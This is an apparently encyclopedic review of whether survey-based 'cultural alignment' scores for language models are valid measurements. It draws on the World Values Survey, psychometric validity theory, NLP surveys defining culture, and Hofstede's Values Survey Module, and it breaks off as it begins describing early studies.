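# Construct validity of "cultural alignment" as a measurable property of language models

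## What is being measured, and what makes a measurement valid

Cultural alignment is the degree to which a language model's answers or behaviour match those of a cultural group. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from huge collections of human writing in which some countries and languages have a far larger share than others. Since the early 2020s, researchers have tried to measure which cultures' outlooks the models reflect. The usual method, borrowed from social science, is to give the model a survey written for people, compare its answers with a country's, and report the closeness as an alignment score. Whether such a score measures cultural alignment at all is a question of construct validity. Psychologists developed this idea in the 1950s for tests of traits that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety and intelligence.

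The human answers most often come from the World Values Survey (WVS), which began in 1981. By its own count, the WVS has covered almost 120 societies, interviewing a representative national sample in each with one standardised questionnaire. The seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2023. It covered 66 countries and had 259 core questions, according to *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024). The WVS began an eighth wave in January 2024 and planned to finish it in 2026.

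One WVS question asks how justifiable abortion is, from 1 ("never justifiable") to 10 ("always justifiable"). IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023), an entry in the data catalogue of the International Household Survey Network, lists how many Chileans picked each number in 2018, and IHSN has the same counts for Australia. In percent of all respondents:

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
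|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile (1,000 people) | 34.3 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 11.9 | 6.6 | 5.1 | 4.8 | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| Australia (1,813 people) | 11.2 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 2.6 | 16.6 | 7.4 | 7.6 | 11.5 | 9.2 | 24.7 |

The average rating is 3.87 in Chile and 6.56 in Australia, without survey weights and excluding the few respondents who gave no rating.

Suppose a language model gets the same question and answers 4. That is 0.13 points from the Chilean average and 2.56 from the Australian one, so on this item the model looks Chilean. In the doctoral thesis *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) put the question to PaLM, a Google model from 2022. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, included it among the ten questions they gave to twelve models. One of those models, Llama 3.1 8B, refused to answer it under every prompt they tried.

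### From a 4 to a claim about Chile

A good deal has to hold before "the model answered 4" can become "the model is aligned with Chilean culture":

1. The 4 is the model's usual answer, and would come back on another run or in a slightly different wording.
2. It reflects something like a view on abortion. A model that drifts towards the middle of any ten-point scale would also produce a 4.
3. A 4 from the model means what a 4 from a Chilean means. Survey researchers call this measurement invariance: the instrument relates to the construct in the same way in every group compared.
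4. The average stands for Chile. Yet the commonest Chilean answer by far was 1, and only 8 percent of Chileans chose 4.
5. Abortion stands for values more generally, so that a match here goes with a match on trust, religion or obedience.
6. Chile stands for a culture. A country is only a proxy for culture, an observable thing that a study uses in culture's place.
7. The match on a questionnaire carries over to what the model does when a Chilean asks it for help.

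In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, the founding article on the subject, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) required anyone who interprets a test score as a measure of something to make public every step in a chain of inference of this kind. The number of steps needed depends on the claim. Predicting the model's next answer to the same question requires only the first step, while calling the model "aligned with Chilean culture" requires most of the others as well.

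### Constructs and instruments

Cronbach and Meehl define a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Researchers cannot observe the attribute directly, so they infer it from things they can observe. Individualism, intelligence and cultural alignment are all constructs. The instrument is the questionnaire or test that yields the numbers, including its wording, answer options and scoring rule, and each question in it is an item. Psychologists need construct validity when they have no outside standard they fully trust. An employer who gives applicants a test with wooden blocks can later check the scores against how well people do the job, but researchers have no independent measure of how closely a language model matches, say, Chilean culture.

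Samuel Messick, a researcher at the Educational Testing Service, argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that scores can describe groups, situations, institutions and objects as well as people, and that the same rules of validity hold for all of them. So a researcher can ask whether a model's survey score is valid without supposing that the model has a mind. But the researcher still has to say which attribute the score is meant to measure.

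According to Jacobs and Wallach (2021), computer scientists long neglected construct validity. Their paper, *Measurement and Fairness*, brought the psychologists' framework into computing. Its most telling example comes from American health care. Hospitals wanted to find the patients who would benefit most from extra support, and they assumed these were the patients with the greatest need for care. Need is hard to observe, so the software predicted future cost of care instead. But people with poor access to doctors run up smaller bills at the same level of illness. When other researchers examined one such system, only 18 percent of the patients it had selected were Black, fewer than expected given the large racial gaps in American health. The calculations were correct, but the developers had replaced need with cost because cost was easier to measure. Using a survey average to represent a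 culture may involve the same kind of substitution, since the average is much easier to measure.

### Reliability

A measurement is reliable if repeating it on the same thing gives a similar score. Jacobs and Wallach describe a New York teacher with more than 26 years of experience whom a statistical model rated 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching skill doesn't change that much in a year, so the rating was measuring something else.

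They explain the underlying idea with a ruler. Write the $n$-th measurement of a person's height as

$$\hat{h}_n = h + \epsilon_n$$

where $h$ is the true height and $\epsilon_n$ the error on that occasion. If the errors scatter around zero, the average of many measurements closes in on $h$. A ruler with its first two centimetres sawn off behaves differently: it reads two centimetres too high however often anyone uses it, and averaging doesn't help. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies the same framework to language models that grade other models' work, draws the line in these terms. Random error is a problem of reliability, systematic error one of validity.

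Most language models choose their words partly by chance, which is an obvious source of random error. Researchers can switch the chance off, and a fixed prompt then tends to return the same answer each time, but the answer can still change with the wording. Nguyen and Ahmad asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 how justifiable homosexuality is, on the same 1-to-10 scale as the abortion question. With chance switched off, ten repeats of one prompt gave no variation. They then varied the instructions around the question, changing the tone and calling the respondent "an average person" or "a typical human being". Of 29 such prompts, 25 produced a rating other than the model's own most common one. Johnson saw something similar in LaMDA, an older Google model, when a question about family used "important", "not important" or "unimportant". A researcher who had run a single wording a thousand times would have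 reported a very precise number that depended heavily on that wording.

Reliability is necessary for validity but far from sufficient. A model that answered 4 to every ten-point question, however it was worded, would be perfectly reliable, but its answer to a question about abortion would not measure its attitude toward abortion.

### The kinds of evidence

Once a score is reasonably steady, the next step is to find out what it measures. Cronbach and Meehl show how with an invented test, X, which correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. X might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students also sweat over a failed exam. The investigator therefore collects more data and finds that X correlates .45 with how tense a student's fraternity brothers find him and .68 with an existing anxiety scale,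 but hardly at all with social class or career goals. The correlations with other signs of anxiety are convergent evidence, because measures of the same construct should correlate. The very low correlations with social class and career goals are discriminant evidence. They make ambition an unlikely explanation, and the case for anxiety would be much weaker without them.

If a model's answers on the WVS resemble those of Chileans, convergent evidence would be a similar result on a sufficiently different instrument. Jacobs and Wallach warn against checking one poorly validated measure against another. For example, scores that predict crime from arrest records will agree with other scores built on arrest records, but all of them will miss crimes that led to no arrest. Similarly, two multiple-choice surveys could agree about a model only because its tendencies in answering multiple-choice questions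 are the same in both. Discriminant evidence would have to show that the alignment score doesn't just reflect those tendencies, or the model's general tendency to agree with whatever a prompt suggests.

Content evidence concerns whether the items sample the whole construct. Messick describes two ways for a test to go wrong, and both apply here. It can leave out important parts of the construct, as a single item on abortion leaves out nearly everything in Chilean life. It can also measure things outside the construct, as a history exam written in difficult prose partly tests reading. One score may also mix two abilities. Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, found this in an etiquette test where a single answer had to express both whether a norm applied to a situation and whether the person in it had followed the norm.

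Another check, the known-groups method, tests whether a measure separates groups that ought to differ. The psychologists Thurstone and Chave gave their scale of attitudes to the church to church members and to people who never went, and the two groups scored differently. Similar scores would have cast serious doubt on the scale. Cronbach and Meehl add that a perfect split would also look odd, because some churchgoers are lukewarm and some people who stay at home are devout. The method is hard to apply to language models because it needs models that everyone agrees in advance are more Chilean, for example, than others, and there are none. Researchers can compare models by the country of the developer or the main language of the training text, but if the scores are alike, they can't tell whether the models are alike or the survey is not sensitive enough to detect a difference.

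Criterion evidence relates the score to something outside the test that people care about, measured either at the same time (concurrent validity) or later (predictive validity). For cultural alignment, the natural criterion is the model's behaviour. If a model's rating of abortion predicts the advice it gives a pregnant teenager, the rating is useful even if its meaning remains unclear. Messick also wants evidence about whether respondents arrive at their answers by the process the theory supposes. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of students who fail a mathematics test because they misread the questions, in which case a low score doesn't indicate poor mathematics.

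Consequences are the most disputed entry on the list. Messick held that the effects of using a score are part of the evidence about what it means, and Jacobs and Wallach follow him. Some specialists objected that this makes the concept of validity too broad. But Messick's rule is narrower than critics tend to assume, because harm counts against a test's validity only when it comes from something the test left out or wrongly included. Suppose a company picks the model with the best Chilean score for a helpline in Santiago, and callers find it rude. If the survey had no items on manners, the rudeness is evidence that "aligned with Chilean culture" was the wrong description of the score.

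Cronbach and Meehl wanted investigators to state how much validity a test has, rather than simply declare it valid. Messick located validity in the interpretation of a score, not in the test itself. So the same score of 4 can be good evidence that a model tends to answer 4 but poor evidence of anything about Chile.

### Does the attribute have to exist?

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argued in *The Concept of Validity* that the field had overcomplicated validity. They consider a test valid if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. *Validity and Truth*, by the same three researchers, reduces the question to whether the sentence "Scores on test X measure attribute Y" is true. This definition does not include correlations with other tests. In their view, researchers should study the process that leads from the attribute to the score.

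An alignment score has trouble meeting this standard because it is a distance computed from the model's answer and Chile's average, so it can't have caused either of them. If anything caused the Chilean average, it was the attitudes of the people in the sample; for the model's 4, it would be some disposition in the model. On Borsboom's account, then, both measurements need to be validated before anyone compares them, and the model's is harder to validate. The model would need a disposition stable enough to count as an attitude to abortion, and an experimenter who changed that disposition would have to see the rating change.

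Cronbach and Meehl had in effect replied half a century earlier that science rarely knows an attribute exists before it starts measuring it. People first judged heat by touch. Then they noticed that a column of mercury roughly followed the sense of touch and was far more regular, and the theory of moving molecules later explained why. A vague construct is acceptable at the start so long as it yields predictions that can fail. This seems right about how measurement begins, but it is very permissive, and a field can stay at the vague stage for decades.

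In practice the two camps would often agree. Both would object to a rating that changes a lot with the tone of the prompt. They disagree about what counts as a successful measurement. If alignment scores predicted, year after year, how well models serve people in Chile, Messick could accept the scores for that purpose, but Borsboom would still want to know what in the model they measure.

### Three things called cultural alignment

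Data can't settle some disagreements about what a test measures, because people define the trait differently. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one psychologist who uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another who includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it doesn't. Cultural alignment has much the same problem. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) defines it as the degree to which a model's behaviour reflects a culture's common beliefs about what is desirable and proper. This definition doesn't specify which behaviour counts or what instructions the model should be given.

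Cultural alignment can mean resemblance. The researcher collects the model's default answers without naming a culture, then looks for the country they are closest to. Nguyen and Ahmad do this with prompts that begin by stating that the model is a human being but give no nationality.

Another is imitation, meaning how well a model answers as a person from a named country or group when told to do so, a method called cultural prompting. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) defines alignment as faithful reproduction of the group the model is told to simulate. Other studies test the model's knowledge directly, without asking it to play a part. *GPT-4's One-Dimensional Mapping of Morality* (2024) had GPT-4 estimate the average answer in each of 63 countries to 18 moral questions, including abortion. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) asked models for the probability that an adult in a given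 country and year, such as Argentina in 2017, would choose each point on the answer scale. A model could do this well without sharing a country's values, just as a demographer could.

The remaining meaning of cultural alignment is suitable conduct, where the model treats people of a group in a way that fits their norms. *AlignCultura* (2026) scores how helpful replies are, given the norms that a user's question brings up. A second language model assigns the scores, so its judgments also need to be validated.

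A model can have any one of these without the other two, as three imaginary models show when compared with the Chilean figures above. Model A answers 4 by default, close to the Chilean average. Told to answer as a Chilean, it still says 4 every time, although a third of real Chileans said 1. When a young woman in Santiago asks how to tell her devout grandmother about an abortion, it scolds her. Model B answers 10 by default, the most common answer in Australia. Told to play a thousand different Chileans, it produces close to the real spread, with 34 percent at 1 and 8 percent at 4. But it uses this knowledge only when asked, and its advice to the young woman ignores her grandmother's faith. Model C refuses to rate abortion, as itself or as anyone else, so a survey can't measure its position. But it gives the young woman advice that both she and her grandmother would find tactful.

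Model C's refusal is missing data in a study of resemblance, but it may count in the model's favour in a study of conduct, because Chileans disagree sharply about abortion and an assistant that volunteers a rating will offend many of them. The type of study also determines how stable the answers should be. A default answer should stay the same when the tone of the prompt changes, while a good imitation must change when the prompt names Australia instead of Chile.

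Jacobs and Wallach found the same problem with fairness, where competing formulas turned out to express competing ideas of what fairness is. They ask researchers to state which idea they are measuring. For cultural alignment, that choice also determines what evidence is possible. Imitation can be checked against new survey answers from the group in question, which the model has not seen. Conduct can be checked by having people in Santiago read the replies and judge them. Resemblance has no comparable criterion, because no outside record exists of what a model's values really are, so a researcher who claims it has to rely on indirect evidence.

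## How researchers define culture when they test language models

To check whether a test of cultural alignment covers the whole construct, researchers first need to say what a culture consists of. Most of those who test large language models (LLMs) for culture work in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science concerned with human language. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee et al., 2024) surveyed 90 papers published since 2020 and reported that none explicitly defined culture.

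That finding is slightly overstated. In their introduction, Adilazuarda and colleagues say that papers either left culture undefined or used a very general formula, such as "the way of life of a collective group of people". *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP* (Hershcovich, Frank and colleagues, 2022), one of the papers they classify, used that formula. Their search terms also included "norms", "moral" and "ethics", so the 90 papers probably include some that were not intended as studies of culture and had no reason to define it. Even so, researchers were scoring models on a property that they described in a phrase, if at all, which makes it hard to know what an alignment score measures.

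### Proxies in place of a definition

Studies that did not state a definition of culture defined it implicitly through their choice of data. A researcher who tests a model on Indonesian recipes, for example, assumes that cooking is part of culture and that Indonesia has a culture. Adilazuarda and colleagues call such choices proxies for culture. A demographic proxy, such as region, language, religion or education, identifies the people whose culture is being studied. A semantic proxy identifies the part of life the questions cover. For semantic proxies, their survey borrows a list of 21 domains in which culture strongly affects how people use words, including kinship, time, food and drink, the body, and emotions and values. A study can combine the two kinds freely. Comparing a model's World Values Survey answers with Chile's, for instance, uses country as the demographic proxy and values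 as the semantic one.

Of the 90 papers, 37 used region as a proxy for culture, 35 used language, and 17 used both. The survey is unclear on whether the 17 are also counted in the 37 and the 35, so the three figures cover either 55 or 89 papers. Region often means country, and countries and languages overlap heavily, so the two proxies are less independent than they look. Few papers study caste, because researchers choose demographic groups that feature in Western debates about diversity and inclusion. Researchers often study gender and race, but they usually test whether models stereotype a group rather than examine the group's own culture.

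Papers are spread even more unevenly across the semantic proxies. Of the 55 papers that used one, 25 studied emotions and values. Adilazuarda and colleagues call this a majority, though it is 45 percent. They attribute the focus on emotions and values partly to convenience, since the World Values Survey provides both questions and human answers, and partly to growing interest in AI ethics. They found no studies of quantity, time, kinship, spatial relations or the body.

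Their example of a typical test comes from Cao and colleagues, who in 2023 asked ChatGPT whether people in a named country believe that claiming government benefits without being entitled to them is never justifiable, always justifiable or something in between. The model must pick one of the listed options, a format called forced choice. The question also asks what other people believe, so it tests the model's knowledge of the country.

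Anthropologists would call a statement such as "About a third of Chileans rate abortion as never justifiable" a thin description, which is an outsider's report that people of a certain kind believe or do something. A thick description, a term Clifford Geertz made famous in 1973, adds the setting and the people's own account of what they are doing. A thick description of one such Chilean might record that she was repeating what her church teaches, that her mother was in the room when the interviewer called, and that she would still drive her niece to a clinic for an abortion.

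Adilazuarda and colleagues mention a case where a model seems to have learned only the thin version of a cultural practice. Hindi speakers choose their pronouns according to the social situation, and other researchers found that ChatGPT had learned a crude rule of thumb for this. The survey also warns that outsiders write much of the digital text about cultures with little presence online. If so, a model that imitates a member of such a culture well, judged by that text, may be imitating what outsiders say about it.

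The remaining gaps are in method. Almost all the studies judged models by their answers alone, and those answers changed with irrelevant details of the prompt's wording. Most datasets were in English. Adilazuarda and colleagues also knew of no study that examined a model in an application for users from a particular culture to find out which proxies mattered there. So nobody could say whether a poor score on, for example, food customs affected someone using a chatbot for legal advice.

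The literature has since grown very fast. Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues (2026), in *CultureMINE*, read 378 papers, more than half of them from 2025. They did not define culture themselves, but let each paper's authors decide whether the work was about culture. They found that people who build datasets still rely more on coarse proxies than on frameworks from social science, and they suggest that this makes the work more convenient and easier to scale but less precise.

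Their list of nine "cultural capabilities" also separates two kinds of alignment. Survey-based alignment is the ability to predict how people of a given culture answer a values survey, and value-driven alignment is the ability to behave according to a culture's values. These are close to what the previous section called imitation and suitable conduct. Resemblance fits neither definition well, yet Adilazuarda and colleagues found that most of the papers they surveyed measured some form of resemblance.

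### Dividing culture into parts

Several surveys have tried to supply what the papers left out, usually by breaking culture into components. Hershcovich and colleagues start from language and list four ways in which cultures differ: linguistic form and style (how people put things), common ground (the knowledge speakers take for granted), aboutness (the topics people care to talk about), and objectives and values. A Polish speaker can offer help in the imperative, which would sound rude in English. A translator into English has to decide whether a Danish *kop* is a cup or a mug. Beer reviews, a standard exercise for software that detects opinions, mean little to people who don't drink beer and may offend people whose religion forbids it. Of these differences, a values questionnaire would detect only the religious objection.

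Hershcovich and colleagues also give reasons to distrust language as a proxy for culture. English speakers don't share a single outlook, and the Nordic countries have a relatively uniform culture despite speaking several languages. Both points are directly relevant to the 35 papers that use language this way.

Two later surveys start from the anthropologist Leslie White, who in 1959 located culture within people, as concepts and beliefs; between people, in their dealings with one another; and outside people, in the objects that play a part in those dealings. The surveys then classify culture in quite different ways. *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP* (Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen, 2024) defines culture as the shared ideas, language and social practices that arise from interaction within a society, and divides it into three branches. The ideational branch covers concepts, knowledge, values,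 norms and morals, and artifacts. The linguistic branch covers dialects and styles, and the social branch covers relationships, context, communicative goals and demographics. The 127 papers reviewed in the survey contain little work on the social branch.

Pawar, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of Cultural Awareness in Language Models*, reviewed more than 300 papers and sorted the text benchmarks, meaning standard tests for comparing models, by the task each one sets. They ended up with eight groups:

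- academic knowledge
- commonsense knowledge
- social values
- social norms and morals
- bias and stereotypes
- toxicity and safety
- emotional topics
- linguistics

These categories describe what NLP researchers had already built, and they would match the parts of a culture only by coincidence. Pawar and colleagues do add to White, though, by borrowing the anthropologist Edward Hall's contrast between societies where people mostly say what they mean and those where much of the meaning lies in shared history and unspoken cues, as in the Japanese *haragei*, or "belly talk". A written rating scale is a highly explicit form of communication, so it may capture more of what people think in one society than in another, which would be a failure of measurement invariance.

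Researchers' maps of culture differ in ways that matter for an alignment score. Liu and colleagues count demographics, including nationality, as an element of culture, while Adilazuarda and colleagues use nationality only to identify whose culture a study is about. Liu and colleagues also distinguish values from norms and morals, arguing that values don't inherently involve ethical judgement. By that rule, the World Values Survey's question about whether abortion is justifiable belongs under norms and morals, but they discuss the survey under values.

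In *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) hand-picked 20 benchmarks and sorted them, regardless of topic, into four framings of culture. Culture as knowledge is a set of facts, such as which foods people eat on which holidays. Culture as preference is a set of shared attitudes, which researchers usually collect by survey. Culture as dynamics is what people do with language and stories in a particular setting. Culture as bias appears only through the stereotypes that a model reproduces. Most of the prominent benchmarks use the knowledge or preference framing.

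A model that faithfully reproduced a country's sexist views on women would do well on a preference benchmark but badly on a bias benchmark. Hershcovich and colleagues had already called this conflict an "impossible position" for researchers, who want to respect every culture's values and also protect the people whom some of those values hurt. They offer no solution beyond working with members of the culture concerned. Cultural alignment and bias are therefore separate measures, and a change in one does not show whether the other has changed.

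### One benchmark in five schemes

Social Chemistry 101 (Forbes et al., 2020) is a good test of whether these schemes agree. It is a large collection of everyday rules of conduct, many drawn from situations described on Reddit, with annotators' judgements of them. A typical rule might be that guests should offer to help with the dishes. Three of the surveys classify the dataset themselves, and the placements below for the other two follow from their definitions.

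| Survey | How it divides culture | Where Social Chemistry 101 goes |
|---|---|---|
| Hershcovich and colleagues | Four dimensions | Common ground or values, by their definitions |
| Adilazuarda and colleagues | Demographic proxies and 21 semantic domains | Social and political relations, with no demographic proxy |
| Liu and colleagues | Eleven elements in three branches | Norms and morals, and also context |
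| Pawar and colleagues | Eight kinds of task | Social norms and morals, by their definitions |
| AlKhamissi and colleagues | Four framings | Preference |

Some of these differences are only in labels, but others change what a benchmark should measure. If the rule about dishes is common ground, the benchmark should test whether a model can correctly report that people in some group follow it. If the rule is a preference, the researcher should compare the model's answers with the share of people who agree, which requires a representative sample. If the rule depends on context, the correct answer should change between a dinner with cousins and a dinner with the boss, and a benchmark that accepts one answer for both misses that difference. The empty demographic entry is the most serious problem because it doesn't identify whose rules these are. Anyone who used the collection to score cultural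 alignment would first have to decide which culture it represents.

AlKhamissi and colleagues also list six recurring faults. Benchmark designers take material from Reddit, X or Wikipedia, whose users are disproportionately Western, male and urban. They treat countries as cultures and let a few annotators speak for a whole group. They reduce moral judgement to rating scales, treat the majority's answer as correct, and ask questions without the history or setting that people would use to answer them. In a table with 21 rows for the 20 benchmarks, AlKhamissi and colleagues mark six benchmarks as treating countries as cultures and 16 as relying on annotators to represent a group.

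Those counts deserve some caution, because sorting benchmarks is a form of measurement and nobody has shown that this sorting is reliable. In their text, AlKhamissi and colleagues criticise BBQ, a test of stereotyping, and CASA, a test of AI agents that act on the web, for lacking context, but in their table they mark neither as having that flaw. They do not fault NormAd, an etiquette test that covers 75 countries, for treating countries as cultures. They fault Social Chemistry 101 for assuming consensus, but in their recommendations they praise it for keeping graded judgements that reflect several interpretations of a norm. Both verdicts could be right if the data preserve the disagreement and people then train models on the most common answer. In that case, the fault lies in how researchers use the benchmark, as Messick would have said.

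### Culture as something people do

All these schemes divide culture into parts or kinds, which anthropologists have long distrusted. As AlKhamissi and colleagues tell the history, Franz Boas argued in 1911 that each culture should be studied through its own history rather than described as a list of traits. Geertz saw culture as "webs of significance", to be studied by interpreting what people's actions mean to them. The sociologist Erving Goffman described social life as a performance that people adjust to their audience. Later scholars applied the criticism to anthropology itself. Lila Abu-Lughod argued in 1991 that the notion of "a culture" makes a group look more coherent than it is. A year later Akhil Gupta and James Ferguson argued that nations are products of politics, colonial history and migration, which leaves little reason to expect a culture to stop at a border.

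*Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) reviews the limitations reported in 57 NLP papers from 2022 to 2024. Forty percent of the papers reported covering too few cultures. About 37 percent reported that their proxy was too narrow or too coarse, and 28 percent specifically mentioned differences within a group. Twelve percent reported that their data were a snapshot of something that changes, and 14 percent raised the concern that they had collected stereotypes. Zhou and colleagues think that all these problems come from the same gap in theory. If so, adding more countries or topics won't fix them.

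Some researchers take their theory of culture from sociocultural linguistics, a family of approaches that the linguists Mary Bucholtz and Kira Hall drew together in 2005. It has five principles. The first is that identity emerges from interaction, so people make culture as they talk. Second, identity exists at many levels at once, from nationality down to the stance someone takes in a single conversation. Third, people signal identity through an accent, a word or a style of make-up that others associate with a group. Fourth, an identity gets its meaning from its relation to other identities. Fifth, any description of identity is partial, because the person describing it has a position too.

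One of their examples comes from fieldwork in an American high school. Lupe, a Latina student, asks Patricia, who belongs to a rival gang, what she is looking at. She asks in Spanish, and Patricia tells her not to, because Lupe's Spanish isn't all that good. Patricia has taken the use of Spanish as a claim to be authentically Mexican, and in rejecting that claim she confirms that authenticity depends on speaking Spanish well. A dataset of cultural facts could record that Spanish matters to Mexican American students, but it would leave out the dispute over who is entitled to it, and Spanish comes to matter through such disputes.

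Context can even reverse the meaning of a sign. In another study that Zhou and colleagues describe, Asian American students imitated a foreign accent both to accommodate their immigrant parents and to make fun of people at school. An answer key could not give the meaning of that accent without also specifying the situation.

Zhou and colleagues' sharpest argument is that projects that extract cultural facts from the internet mainly study the stereotypes of whoever wrote the text. Such facts usually take the form "in this group, people widely accept that belief". Someone who calls a fizzy drink "pop" gives some evidence of coming from the American Midwest. Once other people notice the habit, "Midwesterners say pop" becomes a piece of cultural knowledge itself, and it can outlive the habit. Pittsburgh still has a reputation for unpretentious, sports-loving people that goes back to its industrial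 working class, although many residents now work in health care and universities. Software that searches online discussion for statements about groups collects reputations like these. It also necessarily misses whatever nobody thinks to comment on.

Zhou and colleagues' objection mostly doesn't apply to the WVS itself, because Chileans who rate abortion are reporting their own views. But a language model learned about Chileans from text, and some of that text is people talking about Chileans. When a researcher tells the model to answer as a Chilean, it may reproduce a reputation, in which case comparing its answers with the WVS shows how accurate that reputation is on that question. Cao and colleagues' prompt, which asks what people in a named country believe, has almost exactly the form that Zhou and colleagues object to.

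Under the process view, every account of a culture is partial, so there is no single ground truth to score a model against. Zhou and colleagues concede that this is troubling for people who want to build robust systems. The view doesn't produce an alignment score for a country such as Chile, but it can still be tested. It implies, for example, that people who share a nationality will judge the same reply differently depending on who says it to whom, and an experiment could show that they don't.

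### Declared proxies and content validity

Adilazuarda and colleagues defend proxies on practical grounds, because cultures are abstractions, a single workable definition is hard to find, and researchers have to measure something. They grant that comparing "the West" with one other country is bad sociology, since the West has as many cultural groups as anywhere else. But such comparisons have been enough to show that models do worse on non-Western material. They ask researchers to state which proxies their data represent. Chakraborty and colleagues ask them to justify the choice as well, because language, nationality, region and demographic group capture different things and aren't interchangeable.

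The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Zhou and colleagues accept that many useful goals need no theory of culture, such as making sure an AI agent that shops for groceries doesn't buy food the user's religion forbids, which its developer can test. They would call this localization, the ordinary work of adapting software to a known set of users, and reserve the word "competence" for something much harder. In effect, both sides want narrower claims, such as "The model's ratings on ten WVS questions are close to the Chilean averages", which names its proxies and is easy to check, unlike "The model is aligned with Chilean culture".

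However, declaring a proxy doesn't make it a good one. If the developers of the hospital software that Jacobs and Wallach discuss had declared that they were using cost as a proxy for need, the software would still have selected the same patients. Declaring a proxy lets other people know what to check, but someone still has to show that it tracks what it replaces.

The proxy view at least gives a clear procedure for checking content validity, which is to name the domain and then see whether the items sample it. A typical score built on the WVS does poorly if the domain is culture as a whole. It covers one of the four dimensions in Hershcovich and colleagues' scheme and perhaps two of the eleven elements in Liu and colleagues' scheme. Of the 21 semantic domains, it touches mainly emotions and values, with some social and political relations. Counting categories is crude because they may not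 be equally important, but the score leaves out most of the construct under any of these schemes.

A defender could reply that if people's values shape their manners, their humour and the topics they avoid, then a good sample of values might predict the rest, much as a few well-chosen questions can identify an anxious person. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but testing it would require scores for the same models on several aspects of culture, and few such data exist. Chakraborty and colleagues found that 94 percent of the papers proposing a new evaluation system targeted a single capability. They also cite evidence that improving a model on one capability doesn't automatically improve it on another, which is some evidence against the hypothesis.

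On the process view, the trouble with a questionnaire is that its items are statements without a situation, and Zhou and colleagues locate culture in the situation. Adding a thousand more items on festivals, kinship and food would not fix this. A test with adequate content would have to sample encounters between particular people and allow the same reply to be right in one encounter and wrong in another. By that standard, a WVS score does not measure culture, though it could still show how closely a model's ratings match those of a national sample.

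## Hofstede's questionnaire given to chatbots

A rating of abortion records only one opinion, so researchers who want to compare whole cultures often combine many answers into a few broad scores. The best-known method comes from the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede (1928–2020). Around 1970 he studied a survey of IBM employees in 40 countries. In a 1980 book he argued that national cultures differ along four dimensions, and he later extended the list to six. His questionnaire, the Values Survey Module (VSM), was one of the first that researchers gave to language models.

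The current version, Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013), has 24 questions about work and life, plus six about the respondent's sex, age, schooling, job and nationality. The answers to the 24 run from 1 to 5, and each dimension is scored from four of them. The meanings in this table follow Gerlach and Eriksson's *Measuring Cultural Dimensions* (2021).

| Dimension | Meaning of a high score | Topics of the four questions |
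|---|---|---|
| Power distance | People with little power accept and expect inequality | Being consulted by the boss; having a boss one respects; fear of contradicting the boss; having two bosses |
| Individualism | People look after themselves and their immediate families | Job security; time for private life; a job that family and friends respect; interesting work |
| Masculinity | Society prefers achievement, assertiveness and material rewards | Pleasant colleagues; recognition; a desirable place to live; promotion |
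| Uncertainty avoidance | Uncertain and ambiguous situations make people uncomfortable | State of health; nervousness; managers without precise answers; breaking company rules |
| Long-term orientation | Society encourages thrift and education to prepare for the future | Helping a friend; thrift; national pride; persistence |
| Indulgence | Society lets people enjoy life and have fun | Having few desires; time for fun; obstacles to doing what one wants; happiness |

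### One index worked by hand

The manual gives a formula for each dimension. Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, reproduce the one for power distance as

$$\text{PDI} = 35(m_{07} - m_{02}) + 25(m_{20} - m_{23}) + C$$

where each $m$ is a sample's average answer to the question with that number. Question 7 asks how important it is that the boss consults you, from 1 ("of utmost importance") to 5 ("of very little or no importance"), so the index rises when people care less about being consulted. $C$ is a constant that researchers may choose themselves, for example to keep the scores between 0 and 100. It makes no difference when they compare countries on one dimension, because every country's score contains the same $C$.

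For a worked example, take the answers that ChatGPT gave for "an average American" in 2023, which Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Cross-Cultural Alignment between ChatGPT and Human Societies*, list in full. ChatGPT chose 2 for the respected boss, for the fear of contradicting a boss and for avoiding two bosses. On being consulted it wavered between "very important" and "of moderate importance", which the researchers scored as 2.5. With $C$ at zero, the index is

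$$35(2.5 - 2) + 25(2 - 2) = 17.5$$

A plain "very important" would have made the score 0, and a plain "of moderate importance" would have made it 35. LibreTexts' *Hofstedes dimensions of culture theory* reprints country scores of 40 for the United States and 74 for Singapore. One step on one question therefore changes the score by 35 points, slightly more than the 34-point gap between the two countries.

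Human samples avoid this problem because many people answer. In a sample of 50, the size the manual recommends, changing one person's answer by one step changes the average by 0.02 and the index by 0.7. A model that answers once, in whole numbers, can't express a national average. Even if its answers to all four questions were the exact American averages rounded to the nearest whole number, its power distance score could be wrong by up to 60 points, and would be wrong by about 14 on average if the fractional parts of those averages were evenly distributed.

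### The first three studies

*Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values* (Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein, 2022) predates ChatGPT. The three models it covers, mBERT, XLM and XLM-R, fill in missing words and can't hold a conversation, so the researchers turned each question into a sentence with a gap, such as "Having sufficient time for personal or home life is …". They then measured how much more likely each model was to fill the gap with "important" than with "unimportant". They did this in 13 languages, each standing for one country, and put the results into Hofstede's formulas.

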